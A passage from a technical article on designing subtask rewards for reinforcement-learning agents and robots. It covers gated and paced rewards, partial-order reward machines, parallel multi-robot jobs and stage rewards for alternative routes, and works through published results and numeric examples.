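4. Add the subtask to the completed set and restart the clock.
5. When the robot completes the whole task, pay 2.0.

If T equals T_d, the robot earns 0.3. It earns 0.4 for taking half as long and 0.2 for taking twice as long.

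A subtask that the robot finishes too early never reaches step 3, so it earns no reward, is not added to the completed set and does not restart the clock. A robot that shuts the empty box can still earn the reward later by reopening the box, filling it and closing it again.

This works well when the prerequisite is necessary, but an unnecessary one can permanently deprive the robot of a reward. Under the searing-meat list that requires the meat to be in the pan before the burner is lit, a robot that heats the pan first gets no reward for the burner. When it then adds the meat, the pan is already hot, so a detector that looks for events finds nothing new. Any later subtask that required the burner would also go unrewarded. A detector that checks the current state would find the pan on the lit burner and give the reward a little late. The published pseudocode gives a reward when the robot completes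 a subtask "during" a chunk, which suggests an event, but most of the tests check the current state. Anyone who reuses the rule should check which method the program uses.

The pacing formula could also have favoured the demonstrators' order, because T and T_d start from different moments, but it does not in this example. Suppose the demonstrators always add the chicken first and spend 10 chunks on each food. T_d is then 10 for the chicken but 20 for the apple, since both become possible when the box opens. A robot that also spends 10 chunks on each food earns 0.3 for the chicken and 0.4 for the apple. Its total is 0.7 whichever food it adds first.

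### How much each part of the reward contributes

Yin and colleagues tested the full reward on 16 kitchen tasks from RoboCasa365 and 10 tabletop tasks from LIBERO-Long, both in simulation. Each model had already learned from human demonstrations. The competing methods started from the same models and had the same amount of practice.

| Benchmark and model | Before reinforcement learning | Best competing method | Gated and paced reward |
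|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa365, GR00T-N1.5 | 38.6% | 41.5% | 49.1% |
| RoboCasa365, π0.5 | 39.3% | 41.9% | 45.8% |
| LIBERO-Long, GR00T-N1.5 | 90.6% | 92.4% | 96.6% |
| LIBERO-Long, π0.5 | 90.6% | 94.0% | 96.2% |

They trained GR00T-N1.5 with a reward only for complete success, then added one component at a time to see which ones produced the gain.

| Reward | RoboCasa365 | LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|---|
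| Complete success only | 41.3% | 91.2% |
| With flat subtask payments | 47.4% | 94.7% |
| With pacing as well | 47.9% | 95.9% |
| With gating as well | 49.2% | 96.4% |

The crude flat count gave most of the gain, accounting for 6.1 of the 7.9 percentage points on RoboCasa365 and 3.5 of the 5.2 on LIBERO-Long. Gating added 1.3 and 0.5 points, respectively.

Those last two figures are hard to distinguish from noise. Each success rate is an average over three evaluations, and the standard deviation for the complete reward on RoboCasa365 was 1.1 points. If the other versions vary as much, the standard error of a difference between two averages is about 0.9 points. The flat count's gain is nearly seven times that, but gating's is only about one and a half times. On LIBERO-Long, half a point is two or three episodes out of 500. All three evaluations used the same trained model, so they do not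 show how much the result would change if Yin and colleagues repeated the training.

The benchmark also limits how much gating can help. In 6 of the 16 RoboCasa365 lists, all the subtasks belong to a single unordered group, so the gated and flat counts are identical. The model had also learned from people, who presumably seldom do a late step early, such as shutting a box before filling it. Gating may matter much more for an agent that starts with random actions in an environment where late steps are easy to do early. Yin and colleagues did not test gating without pacing, so the separate effect of gating is unknown.

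Pacing can do more harm than these small gains suggest. When Yin and colleagues replaced the demonstrators' times with an equal share of the time limit for each subtask, success on RoboCasa365 fell from 49.2% to 43.1%, well below the 47.4% from fixed rewards with neither pacing nor gating. A designer without good timing data is probably better off with fixed rewards.

### Sequential and partial-order plans in training

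Other experiments reward the agent only for finishing the task and vary the orders in which it may complete the subtasks. This separates the effect of order from the effect of more frequent rewards.

In *Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Illanes, Yan and colleagues built reward machines from sequential and partial-order plans. One test took place in a simulated office, where an agent might have to deliver coffee and mail. The machine for a sequential plan advances only when the agent does the next action on the list. The machine for a partial-order plan has a state for each set of completed actions, so the agent can fetch the coffee or the mail first. Both machines give a reward of 1 at the end and nothing before.

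The agent chose among skills it had already practised, such as going to the office. In both the office and a crafting game, it did best when it used the partial-order machine and could choose only skills that would advance the plan, even after long training. Agents that could choose any skill needed up to ten times as much training to match a simple program that followed the sequential plan. The partial order thus helped both by permitting more routes and by ruling out irrelevant skills.

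Varricchione and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward machine on three crafting tasks, with ten maps per task and 10 million training steps per agent. Agents trained with a partial-order plan earned higher rewards than those trained with a sequential plan. Agents lost one point per step until they finished, so the higher rewards mean they took shorter or more reliable routes.

A follow-up by Illanes, Yan and colleagues (2020), *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning*, used the plans to control the agent directly, without reward machines. One controller ran skills in a fixed order. Another could choose any skill whose predecessors in the partial order were complete, and learned which choice was best from each position. On the last and hardest office task, the partial-order controller needed 70,000 training steps to come within about 10 steps of the shortest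 route. A controller that could choose any skill, regardless of order, needed at least 1.8 million training steps to do as well, although it eventually came within 5 steps of the shortest route. An agent that learned from individual movements found the shortest route after 3.85 million training steps.

In the crafting game, by contrast, the fixed sequence gave reasonable results after very little training, while the partial-order controller did no better than the controller with free choice. Illanes and colleagues point out that the plan did not describe this game accurately. An agent that carries wood across a tool bench automatically turns it into a plank, even if it needs the wood for something else. When they added a program that checked whether the plan was still valid, the partial-order controller improved a great deal but still did not learn a high-quality policy.

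Illanes and colleagues also proved that, if the plan describes the environment accurately, the best partial-order policy is at least as good as the best sequential one, because the partial order allows every behaviour that the sequence allows. The proof does not cover how quickly an agent finds the best policy. A designer with little training time or an unreliable description of the task may reasonably start with a single order.

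Some training methods impose an order by giving the agent one subgoal at a time. *VaDar* (Saxena, Goel and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a limitation. Once the lunch box is open, for example, either the chicken or the apple has to be set as the next subgoal. The paper's method estimates future success separately for each subgoal and trains the robot on a weighted sum of the estimates, so several subgoals can be active at once.

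### The case for a fixed order

Some designers fix the order deliberately. *Grana*, for example, estimates progress along a list of subtasks that the user supplies. In one of its test tasks, a robot builds a model airplane. It puts a wing in position, adds a screw and then uses a drill to tighten the screw. Reaching for the drill should not count as progress before the screw is in place. During training, the correct progress value for any later subtask is therefore 0 until the robot finishes the current one.

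This rule suits assembly, where most steps rely on earlier ones. If the lunch box list puts the chicken before the apple, the rule keeps progress at 1/4 while the robot adds the apple. Progress rises to 2/4 as the chicken goes in, then jumps to 3/4 because the apple is already there. The user can avoid the stall by listing the apple first. A designer with no preferred order could score each recording with the list that matches it.

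The estimates helped robots learn. On the airplane and a model car, the developers started with a policy that succeeded 25% of the time and trained it to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to those that increased progress. Success rose to 58% on both tasks, compared with 42% when all actions had equal weight. After a second round, success reached 75% on the airplane and 67% on the car, compared with 50% and 42% with equal weights. Each figure comes from only 12 trials, so the difference between 58% and 42% is two successes. The experiments did not compare a fixed order with a flexible one.

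Gupta and Gupta (2025), in *Bootstrapped Mixed Rewards for RL Post-Training*, tested a reward for step order on Zebra puzzles, in which a solver fills a grid from a set of clues. They first trained a small language model on solutions with their steps in random order. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for solving the puzzle and for filling the cells in the same order as a standard solving program.

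Each cell scores 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the difference between its positions in the model's order and the program's. The order reward is the average over the cells that the model filled exactly once. On a nine-cell puzzle, the program's order earns 1, swapping two neighbouring cells earns about 0.89, and reversing the whole order earns about 0.29. The values in the cells do not matter, so a completely wrong answer can earn the full order reward.

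| Training | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.9% |
| Reward for solving only | 32.6% |
| 1% weight on order | 36.3% |
| 5% weight on order | 35.2% |
| 10% weight on order | 35.5% |
| 25% weight on order | 35.5% |

Gupta and Gupta scaled the two rewards so that these weights matched their average contributions at the start of training. A small order reward added 3.7 percentage points, and larger ones gave no further benefit.

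At each step, the program fills a cell whose value follows from the clues and the cells already filled. When several cells can be deduced, any of them would be a sound next step, but the order reward favours the program's choice. Gupta and Gupta did not test a reward that accepted every sound next step, or one that enforced an unrelated order. The gain may therefore come from learning to deduce one cell from another, or from having a consistent routine. They also tested only one small model on one kind of puzzle.

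### Preference, learning aid or mistake

A reward may reasonably include an order that the task does not require, and the reason for including it determines how to write it. For example, a lunch-box reward might favour adding the chicken first.

The order is a preference if somebody would like the chicken to go in first, perhaps so that the apple ends up on top. The designer should then decide how much reward that preference is worth. The chain count deducts two of the four points when the foods are swapped, so a mild preference counts as much as packing both foods. A gated count with a separate bonus of 0.2 for adding the chicken first expresses the preference and still shows that the lunch is complete. If the order is compulsory, the test for final success must check it too. Otherwise, a robot that packs the foods in the wrong order loses some stage rewards but still gets the full reward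 at the end.

A preferred order is a learning aid if nobody cares about the order but the robot learns faster with it. Its weight should be small, and the designer should compare the robot with one trained without it, on task success alone. Gupta and Gupta make this comparison. The designer can also start with one order and allow others later in training, since a permanent restriction may rule out the best policy.

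If the order has neither justification, it is a mistake, often copied from a demonstration. To find such mistakes, the designer can score one run for each valid order and a few failed runs. Under the chain count with event detectors, the lunch with the foods swapped earns 2 points, fewer than the 3 earned by a robot that adds the chicken and then the apple but never closes the box.

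## Unordered and parallel subtasks: what a single number hides

A gated count gives every valid order the same total, but two runs with the same count may have very different work left. Suppose an agent on a grid must collect eight boxes in any order. There are 40,320 possible orders and 256 possible sets of collected boxes, but the count takes only nine values, from 0 to 8. A count of 4 could mean any of 70 different sets.

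| Unordered subtasks | Counts | Completed sets | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 24 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 40,320 |
| 12 | 13 | 4,096 | 479,001,600 |

The missing information matters when the agent has to choose its next move. For example, suppose an agent must collect two boxes at opposite ends of a corridor, ten steps apart, and starts at random in one of the nine cells between them. Its best plan, collecting the nearer box and then walking to the other, takes 12.8 steps on average.

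An agent that sees only its position and the count cannot follow this plan. When one box remains, it needs a single rule for each cell in the middle of the corridor, whichever box that is. "Go right" works only if the agent has already collected the left box, so it must always start with the left box, even though the task allows either order. It then needs 15 steps on average.

### When the completed set is enough

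The designer does not need to record the whole order either. The set of completed subtasks is enough if any two runs with the same set, in the same state of the environment, have the same options and future rewards.

Algorithms that count valid orders rely on this fact. A completed set is possible only if it contains the prerequisites of every subtask in it. Kozma and Tan (2026), in *Faster polynomial-space algorithms for poset problems*, note that these sets, called ideals, are exactly the sets of subtasks that can begin a valid order. An algorithm can therefore go through the ideals instead of the orders. For each ideal, it finds the subtasks that could have come last, removes each in turn, and adds up the numbers of orders for the smaller sets.

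In the dinner task described earlier, the robot boils water (*a*), opens the cupboard (*b*), adds pasta (*c*, which needs *a* and *b*) and takes out a plate (*d*, which needs *b*):

| Completed set | Could have come last | Orders |
|---|---|---|
| empty | | 1 |
| {*a*} | *a* | 1 |
| {*b*} | *b* | 1 |
| {*a*, *b*} | *a* or *b* | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| {*b*, *d*} | *d* | 1 |
| {*a*, *b*, *c*} | *c* | 2 |
| {*a*, *b*, *d*} | *a* or *d* | 1 + 2 = 3 |
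| {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*} | *c* or *d* | 3 + 2 = 5 |

The last row shows that there are five valid sequences without listing them. The same method finds the shortest route for collecting boxes if it also records which box was collected last, because the distance to the next box depends on where the agent is. A learning agent usually has this information already, since its position is part of the environment's state.

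Some reward machines track the order in which subtasks were completed, as well as which ones are done. In the machine that Varricchione and colleagues build from all the partial-order plans for a goal, each internal state is a sequence of past situations. Fetching wood and then iron therefore leads to a different state from fetching iron and then wood, although the agent has the same materials and the same next step in both cases. This construction uses nine states for the two-bridge task, when seven would be enough. For eight unordered subtasks, it would use 69,282 states instead of 256.

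Agents trained with this machine learned better policies than agents trained on a single plan, but took longer to do so. Varricchione and colleagues attribute the slower learning to the extra flexibility. The duplicate states may also contribute, because the agent has to learn what to do in each one separately.

In some tasks, the set of completed subtasks is not enough to determine the cost or reward of the next one. Kozma and Tan describe a scheduling problem in which one machine processes jobs in turn, and a job needs a more expensive setup unless it depends on the job just before it. Two runs that have finished the same jobs may therefore have different setup costs for the next one. An agent that cannot see how the machine is set up must remember the last job. In the pacing formula that Yin and colleagues use for their robots, the reward also depends on the time since the last rewarded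 subtask.

### How ordering constraints reduce the number of sets

Ordering constraints make many sets of completed subtasks impossible. Oka (2026), in *Counting Linear Extensions Faster than 2ⁿ*, bounds the number that remain by dividing the subtasks into chains. Within a chain, each subtask must be finished before the next, so a chain of ℓ subtasks has only ℓ + 1 possible states, from none finished to all ℓ finished. Multiplying the number of states for all the chains gives an upper limit on the number of possible completed sets.

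The limit is exact when no constraint connects one chain to another, as in these arrangements of eight subtasks:

| Arrangement | Completed sets | Orders |
|---|---|---|
| eight separate subtasks | 2⁸ = 256 | 40,320 |
| four chains of two | 3⁴ = 81 | 2,520 |
| two chains of four | 5² = 25 | 70 |
| one chain of eight | 9 | 1 |

Constraints between chains lower the number further. The dinner task has two chains, *a* before *c* and *b* before *d*, so the limit is 3 × 3 = 9. The actual number is 8, because the robot cannot add the pasta before opening the cupboard.

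The minimum number of chains needed to cover a task equals the size of its largest group of mutually unordered subtasks. If that group contains *w* subtasks, there are at least 2^*w* possible completed sets, because the agent may have finished any combination of them. A task with *n* subtasks has at most (*n*/*w* + 1)^*w* completed sets. For example, a task with 20 subtasks, at most two of them mutually unordered, has at most 121 completed sets, compared with more than a million if there were no ordering constraints. A designer deciding whether an agent can track the completed set should therefore consider the size of the largest unordered group much more than the total number of subtasks.

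### Counters, agendas and coupled states

Researchers have developed three variants of the reward machine for long tasks with unordered subtasks. In a numeric reward machine, the user describes the task with a counter, such as the number of boxes left, so the description is as short for eight boxes as for two. But the agent cannot learn from the counter directly because, as in the corridor, the best move with one box left depends on which box it is.

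An agenda reward machine restores the missing information by giving each state an agenda, the set of subtasks still to be done. With eight unordered boxes, any subset can remain, so there are 256 possible agendas. On a grid of 100 cells, an agent that learned separately for each cell and each of the 255 nonempty agendas would have to learn about 25,500 situations. Much of that learning would be repetition, because the route to a box is usually the same whatever else is on the agenda.

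A coupled reward machine removes the repetition by splitting each agenda into one state for each remaining subtask. With three boxes left, the agent occupies three coupled states at once. The researchers' learning algorithm, QCoRM, uses them as follows:

1. It learns one policy per subtask and uses it whatever else is on the agenda. Eight boxes on 100 cells give 800 situations.
2. At each time step, it updates the policies for all the remaining subtasks. A step towards one box also provides information about the way to the others.
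3. For each coupled state, it estimates how many steps the agent will need to finish the whole task if it does that subtask next. After each run, it moves the estimate towards the number of steps the agent took.
4. When the agent finishes a subtask, it usually chooses the next one with the lowest estimate. Sometimes it tries another, especially early in training.

The number of coupled states still grows exponentially, from 1,024 with eight boxes to more than ten million with 20. Each state has its own estimate, but that estimate is a single number, whereas a policy covers every position the agent might be in.

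### Experiments with unordered subtasks

The researchers compared QCoRM with several other methods in runs of up to one million steps. CRM uses each real step to work out what would have happened in other states of the reward machine. HRM learns a policy for each subtask and a rule for choosing between them. DiRL learns the subtasks one at a time, then plans a path through them.

They used four simulated environments:

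- **Delivery:** the agent collects two to eight boxes on a ten-by-ten grid.
- **Office:** the agent takes coffee to two to six offices, and fails if it steps on a decoration.
- **Water:** the agent controls a ball and must touch two to five moving balls of given colours without touching any others.
- **HalfCheetah:** a simulated two-legged robot must reach three or four positions along a line.

The table shows the largest task reported for each environment.

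| Task | QCoRM | CRM | HRM | DiRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery, 8 boxes | optimal, fastest | optimal, slower | did not converge | did not converge |
| Office, 6 offices | best | slower | worse final policy | did not converge |
| Water, 5 balls | fastest | second | worse final policy | worse final policy |
| HalfCheetah, 4 positions | succeeded | failed | failed | failed |

With few subtasks, QCoRM's advantage was smaller or absent. HRM learned fastest with two boxes, and CRM learned faster than QCoRM at first with three HalfCheetah positions. QCoRM's computing time grew in proportion to the number of subtasks, while CRM's and HRM's grew exponentially.

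Ordinary reward machines, which describe progress with true-or-false conditions, ran out of memory in Delivery when there were more than five boxes. The cause was probably the way they encoded events and transitions. The number of possible completed sets alone cannot explain the failure, since six boxes have only 64 sets and the agenda machines handled 256. A designer who meets the same failure should check the encoding before giving up on the completed set.

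### How one subtask ends affects the next

A policy that learns only to finish its own subtask may leave the agent badly placed for the next one. In Water, the agent may need to slow down before touching a ball so it can turn towards another. QCoRM therefore adjusts the reward for finishing a subtask based on the length of the whole run.

The full reward is 1. The algorithm compares the run with its estimates for the best runs so far to calculate how many steps sooner the agent finished this subtask and how many steps longer it took over the whole task. The larger of these two numbers is δ, and if δ is above zero, the reward falls to γ^(δ+1). A further term applies when the agent receives a penalty for each step.

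Suppose an agent has to touch two balls. At full speed, it touches the first at step 10 but overshoots and reaches the second only at step 30. If it brakes, it touches them at steps 12 and 24. With γ = 0.9, the two approaches have these discounted values:

| Reward | Full speed | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the first touch only | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| adjusted reward for the first touch | 0.19 | 0.31 |
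| 1 for each touch | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 1 when both are done | 0.05 | 0.09 |

A reward of 1 for the first touch favors full speed. The adjusted reward reverses this, because the full-speed run takes six steps longer than the best run and its reward falls to 0.9⁷, or about 0.48.

To test what happens without the adjustment, the researchers gave the agent a reward of 1 for each completed subtask. In Water, the agent settled on worse final policies. In HalfCheetah, it learned to run to the leftmost position without slowing down, so it lost time afterwards. This is a direct warning about stage rewards, since the agent earned the same amount for every subtask and could do them in any order.

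The test used a separate policy for each subtask, and no policy received the rewards for later subtasks. A single policy that collects all the rewards has some incentive to prepare for the next subtask, but this may not be enough. In the table, full speed still scores higher than braking when each touch earns 1. Raising the discount factor γ to 0.99 would make braking score higher, by 1.69 to 1.66. A higher discount factor can therefore help when one agent does the subtasks in turn, but it does not help in the next example.

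The adjustment is also limited because QCoRM has one policy per subtask, so it cannot end a subtask differently depending on which one comes next. The experiments always started the agent in the same place, so it could settle on one good order. An agent that starts in different places may need several orders and several ways of ending the same subtask.

### Two robots and five jobs

When robots work in parallel, the count can reward them for finishing later. Suppose two robots share five jobs. Job A takes 10 minutes and must come before job B, which also takes 10. Jobs C, D and E take 5 minutes each and have no prerequisites. Either robot can do any job, but only one robot can work on a job at a time.

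The fastest schedule takes 20 minutes, with one robot doing A and then B while the other does C, D and E. No schedule can be faster, because B has to come after A and the two take 20 minutes together.

The robots could instead do short jobs first. One does C and then E. The other does D, then A, then B, and finishes after 25 minutes. Suppose each completed job earns one point, with a discount factor of 0.95 per minute:

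| Schedule | Completion times (minutes) | Discounted count |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 5, 10, 10, 15, 20 | 2.79 |
| Short jobs first | 5, 5, 10, 15, 25 | 2.89 |

The slower schedule earns more. It moves the second completion from minute 10 to minute 5 and the last from minute 20 to minute 25. Both shifts are five minutes, but discounting reduces a point's value faster early on, so the earlier shift adds 0.175 while the later one subtracts only 0.081.

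No discount factor below 1 puts the fastest schedule ahead. If *x* is the discounted value of a point earned after five minutes, the slower schedule's advantage is *x*(1 − *x*)(1 − *x*³), which is positive whenever *x* is between 0 and 1. Without discounting, both schedules earn 5 points, so they tie.

A bonus for finishing everything would correct the preference in this example. With a discount factor of 0.95 per minute, the bonus has to be more than about 1.16 times the reward for one job. The size needed depends on the durations and the discount factor, so a bonus that works for one set of jobs may fail for another. The designer could also drop the rewards for single jobs, or use potential-based shaping with a score based on the time left.

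The schedules also show that, during the work, the count is a poor measure of the time left, meaning the shortest time in which the robots could still finish.

| Minute | Fastest: done | Time left | Short first: done | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | C | 15 | C, D | 20 |
| 10 | A, C, D | 10 | C, D, E | 15 |
| 15 | A, C, D, E | 5 | A, C, D, E | 10 |
| 20 | all | 0 | A, C, D, E | 5 |

At minute 5, the pair of robots with the higher count is further from finishing. At minute 10 the counts are equal, but the completed sets differ because only one pair has finished A. At minute 15 the completed sets are identical too, although the faster pair is halfway through B and the slower pair is only about to start it. With parallel work, the agent therefore also needs to see which jobs are in progress and how far along they are.

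Rewarding each robot for its own jobs makes the problem worse. In the fastest schedule, the robot that does the long jobs, A and B, receives 0.96, while the other receives 1.84. In the slower schedule, the robot that does A and B does a short job, D, first and receives 1.51. It therefore has a strong incentive to start with D, even though any delay to A delays the whole team.

### One reward machine per robot

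Multi-agent tasks have another difficulty, which is that the number of joint situations multiplies with each robot. Five robots on a 12-by-12 grid can stand in about 62 billion combinations of positions, while each robot alone has only 144. Trapasso and Jonsson, in *Concurrent Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines*, avoid learning over the combinations by turning a partial-order plan into a separate reward machine for each agent:

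1. A planner finds a partial-order plan for the team. The plan includes joint actions, such as two robots pushing a heavy box.
2. The program sorts the plan into one sequence that respects the partial order.
3. For each robot, it picks out the steps that involve that robot.
4. It turns those steps into a reward machine. The machine advances when the conditions for its next step hold, and gives a reward of 1 when it reaches its final state.

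In their example, two robots must push a box from room *a* to room *b*, and the first robot must then carry a pen from room *a* to room *c*. The second robot only helps push the box. The first robot's machine advances when both robots and the box are in room *a*, then when the first robot is in the room with the pen, and finally when it has carried the pen to room *c*.

A robot that has met its own part of a condition stays where it is until the others have met theirs. The joint action then happens automatically. Each robot can therefore train alone, and during the task it only needs to receive information about the high-level effects of the others' actions.

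Trapasso and Jonsson compared this method, MAPRL, with centralised learning, which controlled the whole team with one hand-written reward machine, and independent learning, in which each agent learned on its own. The table gives the number of training steps each method needed to reach a near-optimal policy.

| Task | Agents | MAPRL | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office 1 | 2 | 600 | 21,000 |
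| Office 2 | 2 | 900 | 65,000 |
| Office 3 | 5 | 215,000 | not feasible |
| Maze 1 | 8 | 63,000 | not feasible |
| Maze 2 | 8 | 213,000 | not feasible |
| Maze 3 | 8 | 1,167,000 | not feasible |
| Temple 1 | 10 | 461,000 | not feasible |
| Temple 2 | 10 | 465,000 | not feasible |
| Temple 3 | 10 | 575,000 | not feasible |

Independent learning never reached a near-optimal policy within 1.7 million steps. The tasks required close coordination. In the maze, for example, a bridge collapsed after one crossing, so the climbers had to cross together.

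The results show that a plan can make a very large learning problem manageable, but they do not measure the value of leaving subtasks unordered. MAPRL's plan already specified the joint actions, which happened automatically once the robots were in place, whereas the independent learners had to discover the coordination themselves. Trapasso and Jonsson also did not compare their machines with ones that allow several orders.

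Sorting the plan removes some of its flexibility. Robots can still work at the same time, but each must follow its own steps in a fixed order. In the two-robot example, a planner might assign D, A and B to one robot, in that order. Each robot's machine gives a reward only at the end, so neither robot has a reason to pursue early rewards. But training cannot turn the 25-minute schedule into the 20-minute one, because the machines have already fixed who does what and when. Trapasso and Jonsson accept any plan that works, since finding the best one would take too much computation.

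The construction can also lose an ordering that exists only to prevent a threat. Suppose one robot must weigh some shared wood before another uses it in the factory. The factory robot's machine requires wood and iron, but not the weighing, so the designer would have to add "the wood has been weighed" as a condition. Trapasso and Jonsson suggest adding such conditions, and allowing nonlinear machines, as future work.

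*Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) starts from a strategy for the whole team instead of a partial-order plan. In one of its tasks, the first agent presses a yellow button, which lets the second reach a green one. Pressing the green button lets the third agent through. The second and third agents then press a red button together, which lets the first reach the goal.

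The team's machine has five states for this strategy, plus one for errors. Each agent's own machine merges the states that the agent cannot tell apart. The third agent, for example, cannot see the yellow button or the goal, so it needs only three states: before green, after green and after red.

Varricchione and colleagues proved that the individual machines together give the same reward at every step as the team's machine, as long as events follow the strategy. In their experiments, these automatically generated machines did as well as or better than hand-written ones.

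They also derived limits on the team's chance of success from the agents' individual chances. If each of three agents completes its part 90% of the time, the team succeeds between 70% and 90% of the time, depending on how often their failures coincide. With ten such agents the lower limit is zero, so the designer has to measure the team's success directly.

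## Alternative routes with different numbers of stages

Both kinds of bridge take three stages, so counting completed stages on either list gives a finished bridge the same score. Other tasks have routes of unequal length. In one that Varricchione and colleagues use, an agent in CraftWorld must collect gold or a gem, and the task ends when it has either. To reach the gold, the agent needs a bridge of either kind. To get the gem, it needs an axe, which it makes by turning wood into a stick at the workbench and combining the stick with iron at the toolshed.

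| Route | Stages | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Gold by iron bridge | wood, iron, factory, gold | 4 |
| Gold by rope bridge | wood, grass, toolshed, gold | 4 |
| Gem | wood, workbench, iron, axe, gem | 5 |

The toolshed produces both the rope bridge and the axe, so a detector has to check what the agent made, not just that it used the toolshed.

### One point per stage

Suppose a designer gives one point for each stage on these lists and subtracts 0.01 per time step. On one map, the agent can get the gold in 40 steps or the gem in 60. The total reward is 4 − 0.40 = 3.6 for the gold and 5 − 0.60 = 4.4 for the gem. The agent therefore learns the slower route, because the extra stage adds 1 and the 20 extra steps take away only 0.2.

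A higher step cost can reverse this. At 0.05 per step both runs earn 2, and above that the gold run earns more. This threshold is the reward for the extra stage divided by the number of extra steps, so it varies from map to map. If the gem run took 45 steps, the cost would have to exceed 0.2. To favour the faster route on every map, it would have to exceed 1, the full reward for a stage. A 40-step gold run would then score about −36, and the stage rewards would hardly affect what the agent learns.

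Discounting has the same weakness. If stages come every 10 steps on the gold route and every 12 on the gem route, the gold run wins without a step cost only when the discount factor is below about 0.975.

### Giving every route the same total

The designer can instead choose stage rewards so that every complete route adds up to the same amount. Starting with the stages that routes share is easiest. Wood is on all three routes and iron is on two. If each earns 0.2 and every route totals 1, that leaves 0.6 for the last two stages of the iron-bridge route and 0.6 for the other three stages of the gem route. Grass replaces iron on the rope-bridge route and can also earn 0.2.

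| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| wood, iron, grass, workbench, axe, gem | 0.2 each |
| factory, rope-bridge toolshed, gold | 0.3 each |

Both gold routes now earn 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1, and the gem route earns 5 × 0.2 = 1. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, the 40-step gold run scores 0.6 and the 60-step gem run scores 0.4. The faster route scores higher at any penalty above zero. With a discount factor below 1, the routes' total rewards are only approximately equal, because earlier rewards count for more.

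Yin and colleagues reward a subtask only when all of its listed prerequisites are complete, so a designer cannot specify "either bridge". If the designer lists both bridges as prerequisites for the gold, the agent must build both to be rewarded for it. If the designer lists only the iron bridge, an agent that crosses a rope bridge gets no reward for the gold. Ordered groups cause a problem earlier in the task, because with {wood, iron, grass} as the first group, the agent gets no reward for the factory until it has fetched grass that it does not need. A gate for alternatives should therefore hold several sets of prerequisites and open when any one set is complete.

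### Collecting rewards from several routes

Giving every complete route the same total reward removes the incentive to choose a route for its extra stages, but the agent can still collect rewards from more than one route. If it fetches wood and iron, then picks up grass on its way to the factory, the grass adds 0.2 and brings the total to 1.2. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, the grass is worth a detour of up to 20 steps. An agent that keeps returning for more materials can build both bridges and make an axe before it takes the gold, for a total of 1.9. It can earn 1.6 without getting the gold or the gem.

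One remedy is to commit the agent to a route. The agent then earns a reward for a stage only if some single route contains that stage and every stage already rewarded. Once the agent has earned rewards for wood and iron, it earns nothing for grass, because no route contains all three.

The other remedy is to score only the most advanced route. The program keeps a separate total for each route and rewards the agent only when the highest total rises. Once the agent has wood and iron, the iron-bridge total is 0.4. Getting grass then raises the rope-bridge total from 0.2 to 0.4, but the highest total is still 0.4, so the agent gets no reward.

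The table compares the two remedies with simply adding up the stage rewards. All three schemes pay for a stage only after its prerequisites.

| What the agent does | Simple sum | Commitment | Most advanced branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| wood, iron, factory, gold | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| wood, iron, grass, factory, gold | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| grass, wood, iron, factory, gold | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| makes an axe, then builds an iron bridge and gets the gold | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
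| builds an iron bridge, a rope bridge and an axe, then stops | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

### The cost of committing to a branch

In the third row, the agent finishes the task but earns only 0.4, because picking up grass committed it to the rope bridge. Once it has grass and wood, completing that route earns another 0.6, while switching to the iron bridge earns nothing. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, the agent will prefer the rope bridge even if it takes up to 60 steps longer. A well-trained agent on a familiar map can avoid the loss by choosing the right route at the start. The loss is harder to avoid when the agent discovers only later that something blocks the way to the toolshed.

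Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, let the agent choose which branch to take. They say stage rewards are hard to write by hand partly because an agent can reach some subgoals in several ways. Their language, SPECTRL, has an "or" operator, and their program turns a task description into an automaton that tracks completed subtasks. When the automaton has more than one possible transition, the agent chooses one as part of its action. One of their seven navigation tasks contained such a choice, and the agent learned to complete it nearly every time. But both branches of that task had the same number of stages, so the experiment did not test branches of different lengths.

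A training algorithm can also make the choice, using measured results. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, describe an agent in a building with nine rooms. It must visit either the top-left or the bottom-right room and then go to the top-right one. The task description treats the two routes alike, but there is no direct way from the bottom-right room to the top-right. Their algorithm, DiRL, finds this out by training:

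1. It trains a separate policy for a leg of a route, such as the journey from the starting room to the top-left room.
2. It estimates the probability *p* that this policy succeeds and gives the leg a cost of −log *p*.
3. It looks for the path with the lowest total cost, which is the path with the highest product of success probabilities. It trains further legs only when this search needs their costs.

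This rule does not reward or penalize the number of stages itself. If each of the four gold stages succeeded 90% of the time and each of the five gem stages 95%, the gold route would succeed about 66% of the time and the gem route about 77%, so DiRL would choose the gem. It would choose the gem even if that route took far longer, because the cost depends only on the probability of success.

Jothimurugan and colleagues tested DiRL on tasks set in a 16-room building, with up to five such choices in a row. DiRL learned good policies for all the tasks, while the competing methods failed on all but the two simplest. The training it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of legs. But DiRL uses the same path for every run, and Jothimurugan and colleagues acknowledge that the best policy may need to follow different plans from different positions in the same region. DiRL also has to be able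 to restart training from any situation it has already met, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible with a physical robot.

A milder form of commitment lasts only until the next subgoal. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares an agent that commits in this way with one that chooses the best action for the whole task at every step. The committed agent usually learned faster, but the best policy it can learn may not be optimal. The second agent is guaranteed to reach an optimal policy eventually if it can store a separate value for every situation.

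The committed agent had its clearest advantage in a simulation with moving balls, where it had to touch four colours in a fixed order from random starting positions. This result supports letting an agent pursue one subgoal at a time. But the task has only one route, so the result doesn't show how much harm committing to the wrong branch would do.

### The cost of scoring the most advanced branch

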